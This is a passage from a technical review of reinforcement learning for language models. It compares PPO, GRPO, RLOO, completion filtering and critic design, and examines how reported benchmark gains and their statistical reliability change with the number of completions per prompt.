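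The published abstract reports that the filter improves results by 7.9 per cent on HumanEval, 0.7 per cent on MBPP and 10.0 per cent on LeetCode. The first two figures match the filter's best relative gains over Magicoder, an earlier 7-billion-parameter coding model, and the third matches its gain over BOND. Compared with PPO-M, the best filter on each benchmark improves the pass rate by 3.4, 1.6 and 10.7 per cent, respectively.

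The best-only filter did worse than PPO-S on every benchmark and barely improved on supervised fine-tuning. Zhang and Shen conclude that reinforcement learning also needs bad completions for contrast. The two-answer example from earlier sections supports this. If the policy is right half the time, the true gradient is 0.25, and the best of five completions is right 97 per cent of the time. A critic trained on the filtered completions learns to predict a reward of about 0.97, which leaves a right answer an advantage of only about 0.03. The expected gradient falls to $0.97 \times 0.03 \approx 0.03$, about an eighth of its true size. BOND can learn from the best completions because it imitates them directly and doesn't need their rewards to exceed a baseline.

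### How reliable the percentages are

The three benchmarks have 164, 378 and 160 problems, so the standard errors of the pass rates are about 3, 2 and 3.6 points. PPO-M leads PPO-S by 2.1, 1.2 and 4.6 points, or roughly three, five and seven problems. If PPO-M solved one more HumanEval problem, the share of the gap it closes would rise from 44 to 56 per cent.

Both methods attempted the same problems, so these standard errors overstate the uncertainty in the comparison. Pooling the benchmarks reduces that uncertainty further. According to the reported pass rates, PPO-M solved about 15 more of the 702 problems than PPO-S. If the two sets of results were independent, the standard error of this difference would be about 16 problems. If the methods disagreed on 15 per cent of the problems, it would be about 10, and the lead would still be only one and a half standard errors. The best-plus-random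 filter solved about 13 more problems than PPO-M, so its gain over PPO-M is just as uncertain.

These standard errors cover only the choice of test problems. Another training run with the same settings could give a different policy, and Zhang and Shen report neither repeated runs nor error bars. HumanEval and MBPP share their training data, so the three benchmarks may represent only two independent comparisons. Zhang and Shen also report the best score from five epochs for each method and benchmark. Taking the best of five noisy scores inflates the result, especially for methods whose scores fluctuate more between epochs.

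The reward curves provide some further evidence for PPO-M, though they don't replace repeated runs. PPO-M had a higher reward than PPO-S both during training and in evaluation. Unlike the pass rate, the reward doesn't reduce each completion to a pass or a fail.

Several reported numbers are inconsistent:

- PPO-M's HumanEval score is 80.2 in the main comparison and 80.8 in a comparison of filters. The cost comparison lists a gain of 2.69 per cent over PPO-S, which matches 80.2. BOND also scored 80.8, so the second figure may be a copying error. If it is correct, PPO-M closes 56 per cent of the gap to the best-plus-random filter and all of the gap to BOND.
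- Zhang and Shen say that the model always wrote its most likely answer, which normally means one fixed answer per problem. The score on 164 problems could then be 79.9, 80.5 or 81.1, but not 80.2 or 80.8. The scores may be averages over several evaluations.
- All twelve LeetCode scores in the main comparison are multiples of 0.2, as they would be with 500 test items. With 160 problems, a score of 29.8 is impossible. An appendix gives the benchmark 1,570 prompts. With 500 different problems, PPO-M's lead would be about 1.6 standard errors, compared with 0.9 for 160 problems, if the two sets of results were independent.
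- Two descriptions of the set-up give the critic's learning rate as $5\times10^{-9}$ and $9\times10^{-6}$. The first is so low that the critic would hardly learn, which would make PPO-S a weak baseline.

R-squared for the best-plus-random filter also varies between comparisons, from 0.922 in one to 0.841 in another, both for the supervised policy. The lower value is below the 0.886 for PPO-M, so ranking by R-squared would have placed the filter with the highest HumanEval score below no filter. The second comparison also lists 0.782 for PPO-S, although PPO-S and PPO-M both train on unfiltered completions.

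R-squared can warn against a very poor filter, but it doesn't reliably identify the best one. Zhang and Shen tested eleven strategies, including filters with fixed score thresholds and others that give extreme scores more weight. Across all eleven, R-squared has a correlation of 0.80 with the HumanEval pass rate. Much of that correlation comes from PPO-S and the two strategies that keep only high scores. Among the other eight, the correlation is −0.28 if the best-plus-random filter has an R-squared of 0.841, and 0.35 if it has 0.922. Zhang and Shen also call R-squared an imperfect tool and say the best filter may differ between tasks and reward models.

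### Why filtering might still help

If the filter's lead over PPO-M is real, lower sampling variance is unlikely to explain it. Suppose that rewards are error-free and normally distributed, that the critic predicts each prompt's mean reward exactly, and that most of the score vector is unrelated to the reward. A completion's expected contribution to the signal-to-noise ratio is then proportional to the square of its reward's distance from the mean. With distance measured in standard deviations, five completions contribute 5 in total, of which the best and the worst contribute 1.8 each. Keeping only those two preserves 72 per cent of the ratio, compared with 40 per cent for two completions chosen at random and about 52 per cent for the two that the best-plus-random filter selects.

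With perfect rewards, filtering would make the gradient noisier than training on all five completions. Filtering saves computation because the extreme completions it keeps contribute more than average, but the middle ones it discards still contain information. Discarding them can improve the update only if they have some other problem, such as inaccurate rewards.

The training curves support this explanation. On HumanEval, the filtered method reached about the same reward as PPO-M but a clearly higher pass rate. If its only advantage were a more precise gradient, we would expect a higher reward too. Zhang and Shen conclude that the filter reduces over-optimisation, in which a policy gains reward by exploiting the reward model's errors.

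However, the filter also changes other parts of training. It makes two-fifths as many training passes per iteration, so the policy may move less between rounds of sampling. It also gives the best completions extra weight and changes what the critic learns to predict. Zhang and Shen could have separated reward error from these effects by repeating the comparison with test results as the reward. If the filter still beat PPO-M with correct rewards, reward error could not fully explain its advantage.

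### Later methods that select completions

Nobody seems to have independently repeated the comparison between PPO-S and PPO-M. Later work has mostly developed the idea of training on selected completions, often to save computation.

In *Not All Rollouts are Useful*, Xu, Savani and colleagues (2025) train on only some of the completions they generate, because generation is easier to scale than training. In their test of a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on eight graphics processors, increasing the number of completions per processor from 8 to 512 made generation 21 times faster per token, but training ran out of memory above 32. Their method, PODS, generates a large group of completions for each prompt and trains with GRPO on the subset whose rewards vary most. They prove that this subset always consists of some of the highest-scoring and some of the lowest-scoring completions, so sorting by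 reward is enough to find it. In their experiments, PODS reached ordinary GRPO's peak accuracy at least 1.7 times faster.

These were maths and chemistry problems with checkable answers, so errors in a learned reward model can't explain the gain. In a group with both right and wrong answers, GRPO's gradient estimate is

$$\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_K)\,\big(\bar s_{\text{right}}-\bar s_{\text{wrong}}\big),$$

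where $\bar s_{\text{right}}$ and $\bar s_{\text{wrong}}$ are the average score vectors of the right and wrong answers, leaving aside clipping, the small constant $\epsilon$ and differences in length. Suppose a group has two right and six wrong answers, and PODS keeps two of each. The standard deviation rises from 0.43 to 0.5, which gives the prompt slightly more weight. The difference between the two averages stays the same in expectation, but it becomes noisier because $\bar s_{\text{wrong}}$ now averages two vectors instead of six. PODS accepts this extra noise in exchange for cheaper updates.

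Xu and colleagues cite Razin and colleagues' result that a policy learns faster when rewards vary more across everything it might write. But selecting completions after sampling doesn't change that variation. Like Zhang and Shen, Xu and colleagues found that keeping only the highest-scoring completions can make training significantly worse.

*On Effectiveness and Efficiency of Agentic Tool-calling and RL Training* (2026) applies the same selection rule to models that call external tools over several turns. Updating the policy took more time there than generating completions, and the difference grew with the number of completions. Training on $m$ of $n$ completions reduces the computation for the update by a factor of about $n/m$. But the survey *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026) points out that selecting completions after generation doesn't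 save the computation used to generate the discarded ones. Zhang and Shen's filter has the same limit, since it still generates and scores all five.

Zhou, Ling and colleagues (2026) question in *GEOALIGN* whether the highest scores are reliable. They argue that a few high-scoring completions can pull the policy in a different direction from the rest of the batch, for example because they exploit an error in the reward model. For each pair of completions of a prompt, their method takes the difference between the model's internal representations of the better and the worse one. A small network trained alongside the policy maps these differences into a space where most of them point in a similar direction. If a completion's differences deviate strongly from that direction, the method replaces it with another completion of the same prompt, chosen by the best-plus-random rule.

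They tested this on dialogue with a learned reward model and on maths with checked answers, using Qwen models with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. They report better final performance and steadier training than either PF-PPO or PODS. This is a separate group's test of PF-PPO, but it doesn't show how much of PF-PPO's original gain came from sampling five completions. The link to gradient noise is also indirect, because the method compares internal representations and never computes the gradients of individual completions. They leave a formal connection between the two to future work.

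Filtering inside PPO has a further risk because the critic also learns from the completions that remain. *EasyPPO* (2026) describes this problem when filtering removes completions that reach the length limit before they finish. Removing them from both the policy's and the critic's training improved the reward among completions that did finish. But the policy no longer had a direct incentive to finish, and eventually nearly all of its completions reached the limit. The paper proposes filtering only the policy's updates and training the critic on every completion, although the policy's updates are still biased. Zhang and Shen's filter selects by score instead of length, so it may not cause the same failure, but their critic also learns from the completions that remain. With the best-plus-random filter and normally distributed rewards, it would learn to predict a reward about 0.44 standard deviations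 above the policy's true average.

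## Can more completions replace PPO's critic?

PPO-M drew five completions per prompt and still trained a critic, whereas RLOO and GRPO rely on the group's rewards alone. Dropping the critic avoids training a second large network, but it also loses the critic's token-by-token predictions, which could remove much more noise if they were accurate.

### How the critic lowers variance and adds bias

PPO's weighted sum of the critic's one-step errors goes by the name of generalized advantage estimation (GAE). Wei and colleagues also write it in a form that makes the role of $\lambda$ easier to see. Suppose we count the actual rewards of the next $k$ tokens and let the critic predict the rest. The advantage is then

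$$\hat A_t^{(k)} = r_t + \dots + r_{t+k-1} + V_{t+k} - V_t.$$

This use of a prediction in place of later rewards is called bootstrapping. GAE takes a weighted average of the estimates for all $k$, giving every estimate but the last a weight of $(1-\lambda)\lambda^{k-1}$. The last estimate uses the complete reward without bootstrapping and gets the remaining weight. GAE uses only the $k=1$ estimate when $\lambda=0$ and only the last estimate when $\lambda=1$.

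Let $e_t$ be the amount by which $V_t$ exceeds the true expected reward. Compared with a perfect critic, GAE's advantage is then off by

$$-e_t + (1-\lambda)\big(e_{t+1} + \lambda\,e_{t+2} + \lambda^2 e_{t+3} + \dots\big).$$

The first term depends only on the text before token $t$, so it acts like a badly chosen baseline, which adds noise but no bias. The other terms depend on which token the policy sampled, so they can bias the gradient. They are guaranteed to be zero only when $\lambda=1$.

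A two-token completion shows both effects. The first token selects method A or method B, each with probability one half, and its score vector is $+\tfrac12$ for A and $-\tfrac12$ for B. The second token determines whether the answer is right, with an 80 per cent chance after A and 40 per cent after B. The reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. A perfect critic would therefore predict 0.6 at the start, 0.8 after A and 0.4 after B, and the true gradient for the first token is 0.1.

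With this critic and $\lambda=0$, the first token's advantage is $0.8-0.6=0.2$ for A and $0.4-0.6=-0.2$ for B, so every sample gives an estimate of exactly 0.1. With $\lambda=1$, the advantage is the final reward minus 0.6. If the policy picks A and then gets the second token wrong, the estimate is $0.5\times(-0.6)=-0.3$, which penalises the better method. The next table also shows two faulty critics.

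| Critic's predictions | Average at λ = 0 | Variance at λ = 0 | Average at λ = 1 | Variance at λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All correct | 0.10 | 0 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| 0 instead of 0.6 at the start | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.10 | 0.14 |
| 0.5 after A and 0.7 after B | −0.05 | 0 | 0.10 | 0.05 |

In the last row, $\lambda=0$ gives an estimate with no noise but the wrong sign, so sampling more completions would not correct it. With $\lambda=1$, the estimate is right on average, and five completions are enough for a signal-to-noise ratio of one.

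When $\lambda$ is between 0 and 1, the length of the completion matters as much as $\lambda$. At the common setting of $\lambda=0.95$, the final reward keeps about 60 per cent of its weight ten tokens before the end, but only 0.6 per cent 100 tokens before it. The advantage estimates therefore depend mostly on the actual reward in a very short completion and almost entirely on the critic in a long one.

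### The case against the critic

Ahmadian and colleagues varied $\lambda$ while training a 7-billion-parameter Llama model with PPO on HH, a dataset of dialogues about helpfulness and harmlessness. The training reward was highest at $\lambda=1$ and fell with each reduction, to 0.95, 0.5 and then 0. They argue that variance matters little in RLHF because the policy starts from a capable pretrained model, which puts most of its probability on a few options at each token. This makes destructively large updates unlikely, so they conclude that reducing the variance further isn't worth the added bias. PPO's clipping also seemed unnecessary, since it affected less than 5 per cent of the loss on average and removing it didn't hurt performance.

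A bad critic would produce the same result. With a perfect critic, as in the first row of the table, $\lambda=0$ removes noise and adds no bias, so it should have done at least as well as $\lambda=1$. The experiment shows that this critic's bias hurt more than its variance reduction helped. This could be because the variance was low or because the bias was high, and reward curves alone don't show which.

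Their win rates help somewhat. A win rate here is the share of test prompts on which GPT-4, used in place of a human judge, preferred the policy's completion to a reference completion. TL;DR is a summarisation dataset.

| Method | TL;DR | HH (Pythia) | HH (Llama) |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 67.6 | 29.2 | 32.0 |
| Vanilla policy gradient | 70.4 | 36.4 | 52.3 |
| REINFORCE | 70.7 | 37.9 | 55.3 |
| RLOO, K = 2 | 74.2 | 47.6 | 62.2 |
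| RLOO, K = 4 | 77.9 | 43.7 | 64.1 |
| RAFT, K = 2 | 72.1 | 37.7 | 58.4 |
| RAFT, K = 4 | 73.2 | 42.1 | 63.3 |

Vanilla policy gradient keeps the critic as a baseline but uses $\lambda=1$ and no clipping. REINFORCE replaces the critic with a running average of rewards and treats the whole completion as one action. We can therefore split RLOO's lead over PPO into four steps.

| Change | TL;DR | HH (Pythia) | HH (Llama) |
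|---|---|---|---|
| From PPO to vanilla policy gradient | +2.8 | +7.2 | +20.3 |
| From the critic to a running average | +0.3 | +1.5 | +3.0 |
| From one completion to two, with RLOO's baseline | +3.5 | +9.7 | +6.9 |
| From two completions to four | +3.7 | −3.9 | +1.9 |

The first two steps, which replace PPO with REINFORCE, account for 30, 60 and 73 per cent of RLOO's lead at $K=4$ and need no extra completions. Most of these gains come from the first step. Removing the clipping made little difference, so the likely cause is reduced bootstrapping.

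The second step suggests that the critic was poor. A critic that can distinguish easy prompts from hard ones should be a much better baseline than a running average, yet replacing the critic with a running average didn't lower the win rate on any of the three. The win rates come from 1,000 test prompts, so the difference between two of them has a standard error of about 2 points, and the small gains from this step could be due to chance.

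The third step is hard to reconcile with the claim that variance matters little. A second completion and a leave-one-out baseline lower the variance of the gradient without adding bias, and raised the win rate by 3.5 to 9.7 points. Some of this gain comes from extra computation. With the same number of steps and prompts per step, RLOO with $K=4$ generates four times as many completions as REINFORCE. Giving REINFORCE four times as many prompts might have closed part of the gap.

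Sampling four completions per prompt instead of two raised the average win rate only from 61.3 to 61.9. The win rate fell 3.9 points on HH with Pythia and rose 3.7 on TL;DR, but both changes are just under two standard errors, so these results don't establish whether $K=4$ is better than $K=2$.

The comparison with RAFT, which trains only on the best completion of each prompt, depends heavily on the same doubtful column, HH with Pythia. RAFT trails RLOO by an average of 5.2 points at $K=2$ and 2.4 at $K=4$. Nearly all of the net narrowing comes from that column, where RAFT gained 4.4 points and RLOO lost 3.9. On TL;DR, the gap grows from 2.1 to 4.7. The averages are therefore weak evidence that the choice of method matters less with more completions.

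PPO's training run on HH with Llama also appears to have failed. Its answers averaged 16.5 tokens, compared with 39.1 for vanilla policy gradient, 47.2 for REINFORCE and about 60 for RLOO. Apart from DPO, the methods rank in almost the same order by length as by win rate, so the judge may have partly rewarded fuller answers. RLOO's 32-point lead there is therefore a poor estimate of how much a well-trained critic would help or hurt.

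### How accurate is a trained critic?

In *VinePPO*, Kazemnejad, Aghajohari and colleagues (2024) measured a critic's errors. They trained models of 1.1 and 7 billion parameters on two sets of maths problems, with a reward of 1 for a right answer. To estimate the true value of a partial solution, they had the policy finish it 256 times and took the share of right answers. They compared the critic's predictions with these estimates.

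For the 7-billion-parameter model on the MATH competition problems, the critic's accuracy was low at first but rose until about 65 per cent of its predictions were within 0.05 of the true value. It sometimes gave high values to partial solutions that almost never led to a right answer. When the researchers sampled five possible next steps from the same point, the critic picked the best one at close to the chance rate of 20 per cent for most of training. Its errors also grew towards the end of a solution. The researchers suggest that the critic memorised the early steps, which resemble its training data, and failed to generalise to the more varied later ones.

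This critic explained 70 to 90 per cent of the variance in rewards, the usual measure of how well a critic is trained. A critic can probably score that high by learning which problems are easy, but that doesn't help it compare two steps within the same solution. So high explained variance doesn't show that bootstrapping from the critic is safe, though low explained variance is still a warning sign.

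VinePPO replaces the critic with more sampling. At each step of a solution, the current policy samples nine continuations, and their average reward is the value estimate. The advantage of a step is the value estimate after it minus the one before it. This has the same form as GAE with $\lambda=0$, but it is unbiased because fresh continuations give the right value on average. The policy doesn't train on the continuations.

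Suppose a solution has a 50% chance of success both before and after some step. With a perfect critic and $\lambda=1$, PPO's advantage estimate for that step has a variance of 0.25. If VinePPO samples nine continuations before the step and nine after, its estimate has a variance of $2\times0.25/9 \approx 0.056$. VinePPO can therefore be less noisy than PPO with a perfect critic when PPO uses $\lambda=1$.

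Kazemnejad and colleagues ran PPO at $\lambda=1$, which had worked best in their tuning. At that setting the critic serves only as a baseline and can't bias the gradient, so VinePPO's advantage over PPO must come from lower variance. Part of the variance it removes is noise that PPO could have avoided with a smaller $\lambda$ if its critic had been reliable. The result is further evidence that variance matters even with a pretrained model.

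VinePPO reached higher test accuracy than PPO, RLOO and GRPO with both models and on both datasets. With the smaller model, it matched PPO's best accuracy in a ninth of the steps, but each step took up to five times as long, so it got there three times as fast. With the larger model, it needed about a third of the steps, each took up to twice as long, and it got there 1.5 times as fast. Raising the number of continuations from one to three to nine improved accuracy and shortened the total time.

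All the methods trained on the same number of completions, with PPO using eight per prompt, but VinePPO also sampled continuations, about 90 for a ten-step solution. A stricter test would let RLOO or GRPO use as much computation as VinePPO to sample more full completions. VinePPO must also be able to restart from any point. For text, this only requires feeding the partial solution back to the policy, but an agent that edits files or sends messages would need its environment restored as well.

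### Repairing the critic

Other researchers kept the critic and changed how it trains. In *What's Behind PPO's Collapse in Long-CoT?*, Yuan, Yue and colleagues (2025) studied PPO on maths problems that need long written reasoning. With standard settings, accuracy fell as soon as training started, and completions became much shorter. The researchers identified two causes.

One problem is the common practice of starting the critic as a copy of the reward model. A reward model is trained to score only finished completions and tends to give unfinished ones low scores. Yuan and colleagues found that early tokens therefore received advantages that were too high, and they blame this for the shorter completions. That can't be the whole explanation, because an error that depends only on a token's position, not on which token the policy chose, cancels out of the average gradient, as any baseline does.

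The error formula suggests a likely mechanism. The advantage contains the actual reward if the policy ends its completion, but if the policy continues, a $\lambda$ below 1 replaces much of that reward with the critic's predictions for unfinished text. Those predictions are too low, so ending early looks better than it is. This bias could also explain the 16.5-token answers in Ahmadian and colleagues' PPO run.

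The other cause is that the critic's own training targets use $\lambda=0.95$. In a completion of thousands of tokens, almost none of the final reward reaches the early tokens, so the critic learns mostly from its own predictions.

The repair, VC-PPO, first trains the critic on completions from a fixed policy until the critic's error is low, and only then trains the policy. It also uses different values of $\lambda$ for the critic's targets (1) and the policy's advantages (0.95). On problems from the AIME, an American maths competition, these changes raised PPO's score from 5.6 to 49.0. Yuan and colleagues argue that the policy can use any critic without extra bias, but their derivation only removes the prediction that PPO subtracts. The later predictions still enter the advantage when $\lambda$ is below 1.

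*VAPO* (2025), also from ByteDance, adjusts the policy's $\lambda$ to the length $l$ of each completion:

$$\lambda = 1 - \frac{1}{\alpha\,l}.$$

With a suitable constant $\alpha$, the final reward keeps a similar weight at the first token whether the completion has 100 tokens or 10,000. For long completions that weight is about $e^{-1/\alpha}$, or 14 per cent at $\alpha=0.5$. This and several other changes raised PPO's score on the 2024 AIME from 5 to 60.4 for a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model. DAPO, a strong method without a critic, has a reported score over 10 points lower.

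*VAPO* also uses group sampling, which combines GRPO's practice of drawing several completions per prompt with a critic. It does this to address the rarity of correct answers, as do its wider clipping range and an extra loss that trains the policy to imitate its own successes. The paper reports ablations that support these components, so more completions seem to be useful even when PPO has a repaired critic. The lead over DAPO doesn't measure the value of the critic alone, because the two methods differ in other ways too.

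A simpler option is to set $\lambda=1$ for the policy too and keep the critic only as a baseline. *CVPO* (2026), which proposes a further fix, warns that using complete returns this way makes training fluctuate more. Wei and colleagues list five methods that use a critic and report strong results relative to GRPO, including VAPO and Open-Reasoner-Zero, an open-source project from 2025. They note that such comparisons usually cover a single batch size.

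### PPO and GRPO with equal numbers of completions

Wei and colleagues compared PPO and GRPO at different batch sizes, giving both the same number of completions per update. PPO drew one completion per prompt and GRPO drew up to 16. Their PPO includes the fixes described above: a pretrained critic, $\lambda=1$ for the critic's targets and a length-adjusted $\lambda$ for the policy. The parameter $\alpha$ controls this length adjustment, and a smaller $\alpha$ means more bootstrapping. At $\alpha=0.1$ the final reward has almost no weight at the start of a long completion, while at $\alpha=1.5$ it has about half.

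They trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on maths problems and a 4-billion-parameter one on computer terminal tasks lasting up to 64 turns. The table shows average test scores.

| Task | Completions per update | GRPO | PPO, α = 0.1 | PPO, α = 0.5 | PPO, α = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths | 4 | 40.3 | 42.4 | 43.0 | 41.5 |
| Maths | 16 | 43.3 | 44.7 | 45.2 | 44.3 |
| Maths | 64 | 44.9 | 45.9 | 45.7 | 45.8 |
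| Maths | 256 | 46.5 | 46.0 | 47.3 | 47.2 |
| Maths | 1,024 | 48.3 | 46.3 | 48.1 | 47.9 |
| Maths | 4,096 | 48.1 | 46.9 | 48.2 | 48.1 |
| Terminal | 128 | 29.1 | – | 33.8 | 32.0 |
| Terminal | 512 | 32.9 | – | 37.5 | 38.8 |
| Terminal | 2,048 | 38.9 | – | 39.1 | 38.5 |

With enough completions, GRPO matches PPO. In maths this takes 256 to 1,024 completions per update, depending on how much PPO bootstraps, and in the terminal tasks it takes about 2,048. The maths scores are averages over three training runs, but each terminal score comes from a single run, so another run could change the size of PPO's lead there.

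The $\alpha=0.1$ column shows the harm from bias. This version of PPO beats GRPO with 4 or 16 completions, but from 64 to 4,096 completions it gains only 1 point while GRPO gains 3.2. The harm from bootstrapping therefore depends on the batch size, and Ahmadian and colleagues' ranking of $\lambda$ values might have been different with fewer completions or a better critic.

The earlier formula for the expected cosine similarity with the true gradient accounts for this pattern once it allows for bias. If $c$ is the cosine similarity between an estimator's average gradient and the true one, and $\nu$ is its noise scale, the expected similarity with $N$ completions is approximately

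$$\frac{c}{\sqrt{1+\nu/N}}.$$

Sampling more completions shrinks $\nu/N$ but can't raise the expected similarity above $c$. Suppose PPO has $c=0.8$ and $\nu=500$, while GRPO has $c=1$ and $\nu=2{,}000$. With 128 completions, the expected similarity is 0.36 for PPO and 0.25 for GRPO. With 8,192, it is 0.78 for PPO and 0.90 for GRPO. GRPO matches PPO at about 2,200 completions. If lighter bootstrapping changed PPO's values to $c=0.95$ and $\nu=1{,}000$, GRPO would need about 8,300 completions to match it.

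Wei and colleagues checked this formula on Pendulum and HalfCheetah, where they could compute a reference gradient from about two million samples. In HalfCheetah, the formula had a median error of 0.003. PPO's average gradient was always less well aligned with the reference than GRPO's, but its noise scale was lower in 66 of 90 comparisons. GRPO needed more samples per update to overtake PPO on longer tasks. In Pendulum with $\alpha=0.1$, it needed 4 for episodes of 5 actions, 256 for 25 actions and 65,536 for 200. Wei and colleagues didn't make the same measurements on critics for language models.

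Their critics also received information hidden from the policy, such as the reference answer. Near the end of a completion, these critics explained 97 per cent of the variance in reward, compared with 53 per cent for an ordinary critic. Yet in maths, average test scores with the two kinds of critic were within 0.3 points of each other. The terminal tasks had no such comparison, so PPO's lead there may depend partly on the hidden information.

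### When a critic earns its cost

Kazemnejad and colleagues report that a critic and its optimiser take up 112 gigabytes of memory for a 7-billion-parameter model. The critic must also process and train on every completion. Whether using a critic is worthwhile depends mainly on how much compute it takes to generate more completions instead.

In the terminal tasks, generation used about 80 per cent of GRPO's computation. PPO with 128 completions per update scored 33.8 and used an estimated 91 GPU-hours, while GRPO needed 512 completions and 342 GPU-hours to score 32.9. The PPO estimate leaves out about 50 GPU-hours of critic pretraining, which all the PPO runs shared. Even counting all of that pretraining, this PPO run used less than half as much computation as GRPO. With 2,048 completions per update, however, GRPO matched PPO with 18 to 29 per cent less computation.

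A critic is most useful when completions are long and take a lot of compute to generate, each batch contains few of them, and the reward arrives only at the end. *Value-Gradient Hypothesis of RL for LLMs* (2026) cites evidence from reinforcement learning outside language models that group baselines generally couldn't replace a critic in working out which actions led to a reward. When completions are short and take little compute, generating more of them is simpler than using a critic and avoids the risk of bias from a faulty one.

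Ordinary RLHF has features of both cases. Its completions are fairly short, which favours dropping the critic, but its batches can be small, which favours keeping it. InstructGPT used 64 completions per gradient step, and at that size PPO still led GRPO by about a point in maths. But that maths experiment rewarded answers by checking them and used a pretrained critic. For learned reward models, the win rates above are still the most direct comparison, though the PPO run behind them probably had a poor critic.

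## How quickly do the gains level off as completions are added?

For PPO with a fixed critic, the sampling noise within each prompt falls as $1/K$. Increasing the completions per prompt from one to four removes 75 per cent of the original noise, from four to 16 another 19 per cent, and from 16 to 512 only 6 per cent more. RLOO's variance falls roughly as $1/(K-1)$, so it levels off similarly. If test scores rose in proportion to the noise removed, four completions would give four-fifths of the gain from 16, and hundreds would add very little. Some experiments fit this prediction, but in others the largest gains come well beyond 16.

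### PPO with one to 16 completions per prompt

Hou, Du and colleagues (2024) ran the most direct test on PPO in *Does RLHF Scale?* They trained GLM4-9B, a 9-billion-parameter language model, with $K$ = 1, 2, 4, 8 or 16 completions per prompt. Each round of sampling covered 1,024 prompts and led to eight gradient steps for every $K$, so the number of completions per gradient step grew from 128 at $K = 1$ to 2,048 at $K = 16$.

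On most tasks, scores rose with $K$. The largest gains came between one and four completions, and the gains slowed between eight and 16. MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, showed no consistent trend. On AlignBench, which evaluates open-ended answers in Chinese, scores dropped markedly at 16 completions. Hou and colleagues recommend four or eight completions for most purposes.

They also ran GRPO and used reward models of two sizes. The next table gives average scores on MMLU and four reasoning benchmarks. The model averaged 50.7 before reinforcement learning.

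| Method | Reward model | K = 4 | K = 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 9 billion parameters | 52.3 | 53.0 |
| GRPO | 9 billion parameters | 52.0 | 53.1 |
| PPO | 32 billion parameters | 53.5 | 53.6 |
| GRPO | 32 billion parameters | 53.6 | 53.9 |

Increasing the number of completions from 4 to 16 raised scores by 0.1 to 1.1 points. Switching to the larger reward model while keeping $K=4$ raised them by 1.2 points for PPO and 1.6 for GRPO. These figures understate the improvement on the other four benchmarks because they include MMLU, which training barely changed. On those four, four completions produced about 70 per cent of the gain from 16 with the smaller reward model, and about 90 per cent with the larger one.

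PPO and GRPO never differ by more than 0.3 points, which is too little to rank them. The study reports no repeated runs, and one benchmark, GPQA, has only a few hundred questions, which gives its score a standard error of 2 to 3 points. The two methods were also more alike than usual, because Hou and colleagues centred and scaled the rewards within each prompt's group for both PPO and GRPO. Every group then has an average reward of zero, so PPO's critic has no differences in prompt difficulty left to learn.

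This scaling can't work at $K=1$, where subtracting the group mean always leaves zero, and the paper doesn't explain what replaced it in that run. Part of the gain between one and four completions may therefore come from the scaling rather than the additional completions.

The drop on AlignBench matters because AlignBench is the only one of these tests that resembles ordinary RLHF, with open-ended answers and no answer key. The smaller reward model also did clearly better there, and Hou and colleagues suggest that the larger one had overfitted noise in the preference data. More completions would make that kind of error worse, since a more precise gradient also reflects the reward model's mistakes more precisely. Training rewards rose faster with more completions, but rewards kept rising during training after scores on most reasoning tasks had almost stopped improving, so a faster rise is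 weak evidence of a better model.

### Choosing the best completion gains more than training

Hou and colleagues also used the reward models for best-of-N selection, in which the model writes $N$ answers to a test question and a reward model picks one. Accuracy on the reasoning benchmarks rose far more with $N$ this way than when PPO trained on $N$ completions per prompt. They conclude that policy optimisation leaves room for improvement.

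The comparison favours selection, however, because selection gets several attempts at the test question itself. If a model answers correctly 20 per cent of the time and the reward model is perfect, the best of four answers is right 59 per cent of the time and the best of 16 is right 97 per cent of the time. Training uses its completions to estimate an update on other questions, and the trained model then answers the test question once. The best-of-N curve measures how often a larger sample contains a good answer that the reward model can find, so it is only weak evidence of how much a more precise gradient should help.

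### Larger batches and the comparison with DPO

In *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?*, Xu, Fu and colleagues (2024) increased PPO's batch size from 64 in their basic version to 512 in their default, but did not isolate the effect of the number of completions per prompt. The table shows the percentage of problems that a 34-billion-parameter Code Llama model solved with at least one of five programs on APPS, a set of programming problems at three levels of difficulty. Iterative DPO trains on pairs of the model's own programs, which tests have labelled right or wrong.

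| Method | Introductory | Interview | Competition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 38.6 | 10.1 | 3.9 |
| Iterative DPO | 34.2 | 9.3 | 3.7 |
| PPO, batch of 64 | 18.0 | 2.4 | 1.1 |
| With normalised advantages | 38.1 | 11.4 | 4.6 |
| With a larger batch as well | 42.3 | 14.6 | 7.5 |
| With a moving reference model as well | 44.4 | 18.0 | 9.1 |

DPO did much better than the basic version of PPO, but normalising the advantages, which takes no extra completions, was enough to put PPO ahead. The larger batch then increased PPO's lead from 3.9 to 8.1 points on introductory problems and from 0.9 to 3.8 points on competition problems. The large effect of normalisation adds to the doubt about the $K=1$ run in the previous experiment.

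The benefit of the larger batch depended on the task. Compared with the smaller batch, it raised the pass rate by 11 per cent on introductory problems, 28 per cent on interview problems and 63 per cent on competition problems. On HH, the dialogue dataset, both versions scored 0.716 on an independent reward model. On CodeContest, another programming benchmark, the larger batch raised the share of problems solved within 1,000 attempts from 15.4 to 19.6 per cent but lowered the share solved within ten from 6.8 to 5.1 per cent.

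Xu and colleagues trained on the programming problems for 16 passes. If they did so with both batch sizes, the two runs used the same total number of completions, and the run with the larger batch made one-eighth as many updates. Its better results on APPS would then mean that making updates more precise helped more than making more of them. They report only one run per setting.

### From 16 completions to 512

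Liu, Lu and colleagues (2025) tested many more completions per prompt in *BroRL*. They started from a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model that had completed 3,000 steps of reinforcement learning and stopped improving, then continued training it with either the original 16 completions per prompt or 512. Rewards came from checking the answers, and both versions used PPO's clipped update with group-mean baselines instead of a critic.

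| Further training | Completions generated | Hours | Maths | Code | Reasoning Gym |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 61.69 | 52.00 | 61.29 |
| K = 16, 225 steps | 4.4 million | 56 | 62.08 | 52.26 | 62.10 |
| K = 16, 535 steps | 10.4 million | 134 | 62.02 | 52.74 | 61.45 |
| K = 512, 107 steps | 11.2 million | 98 | 62.62 | 53.31 | 62.71 |
| K = 512, 191 steps | 20.0 million | 174 | 63.03 | 54.20 | 63.09 |

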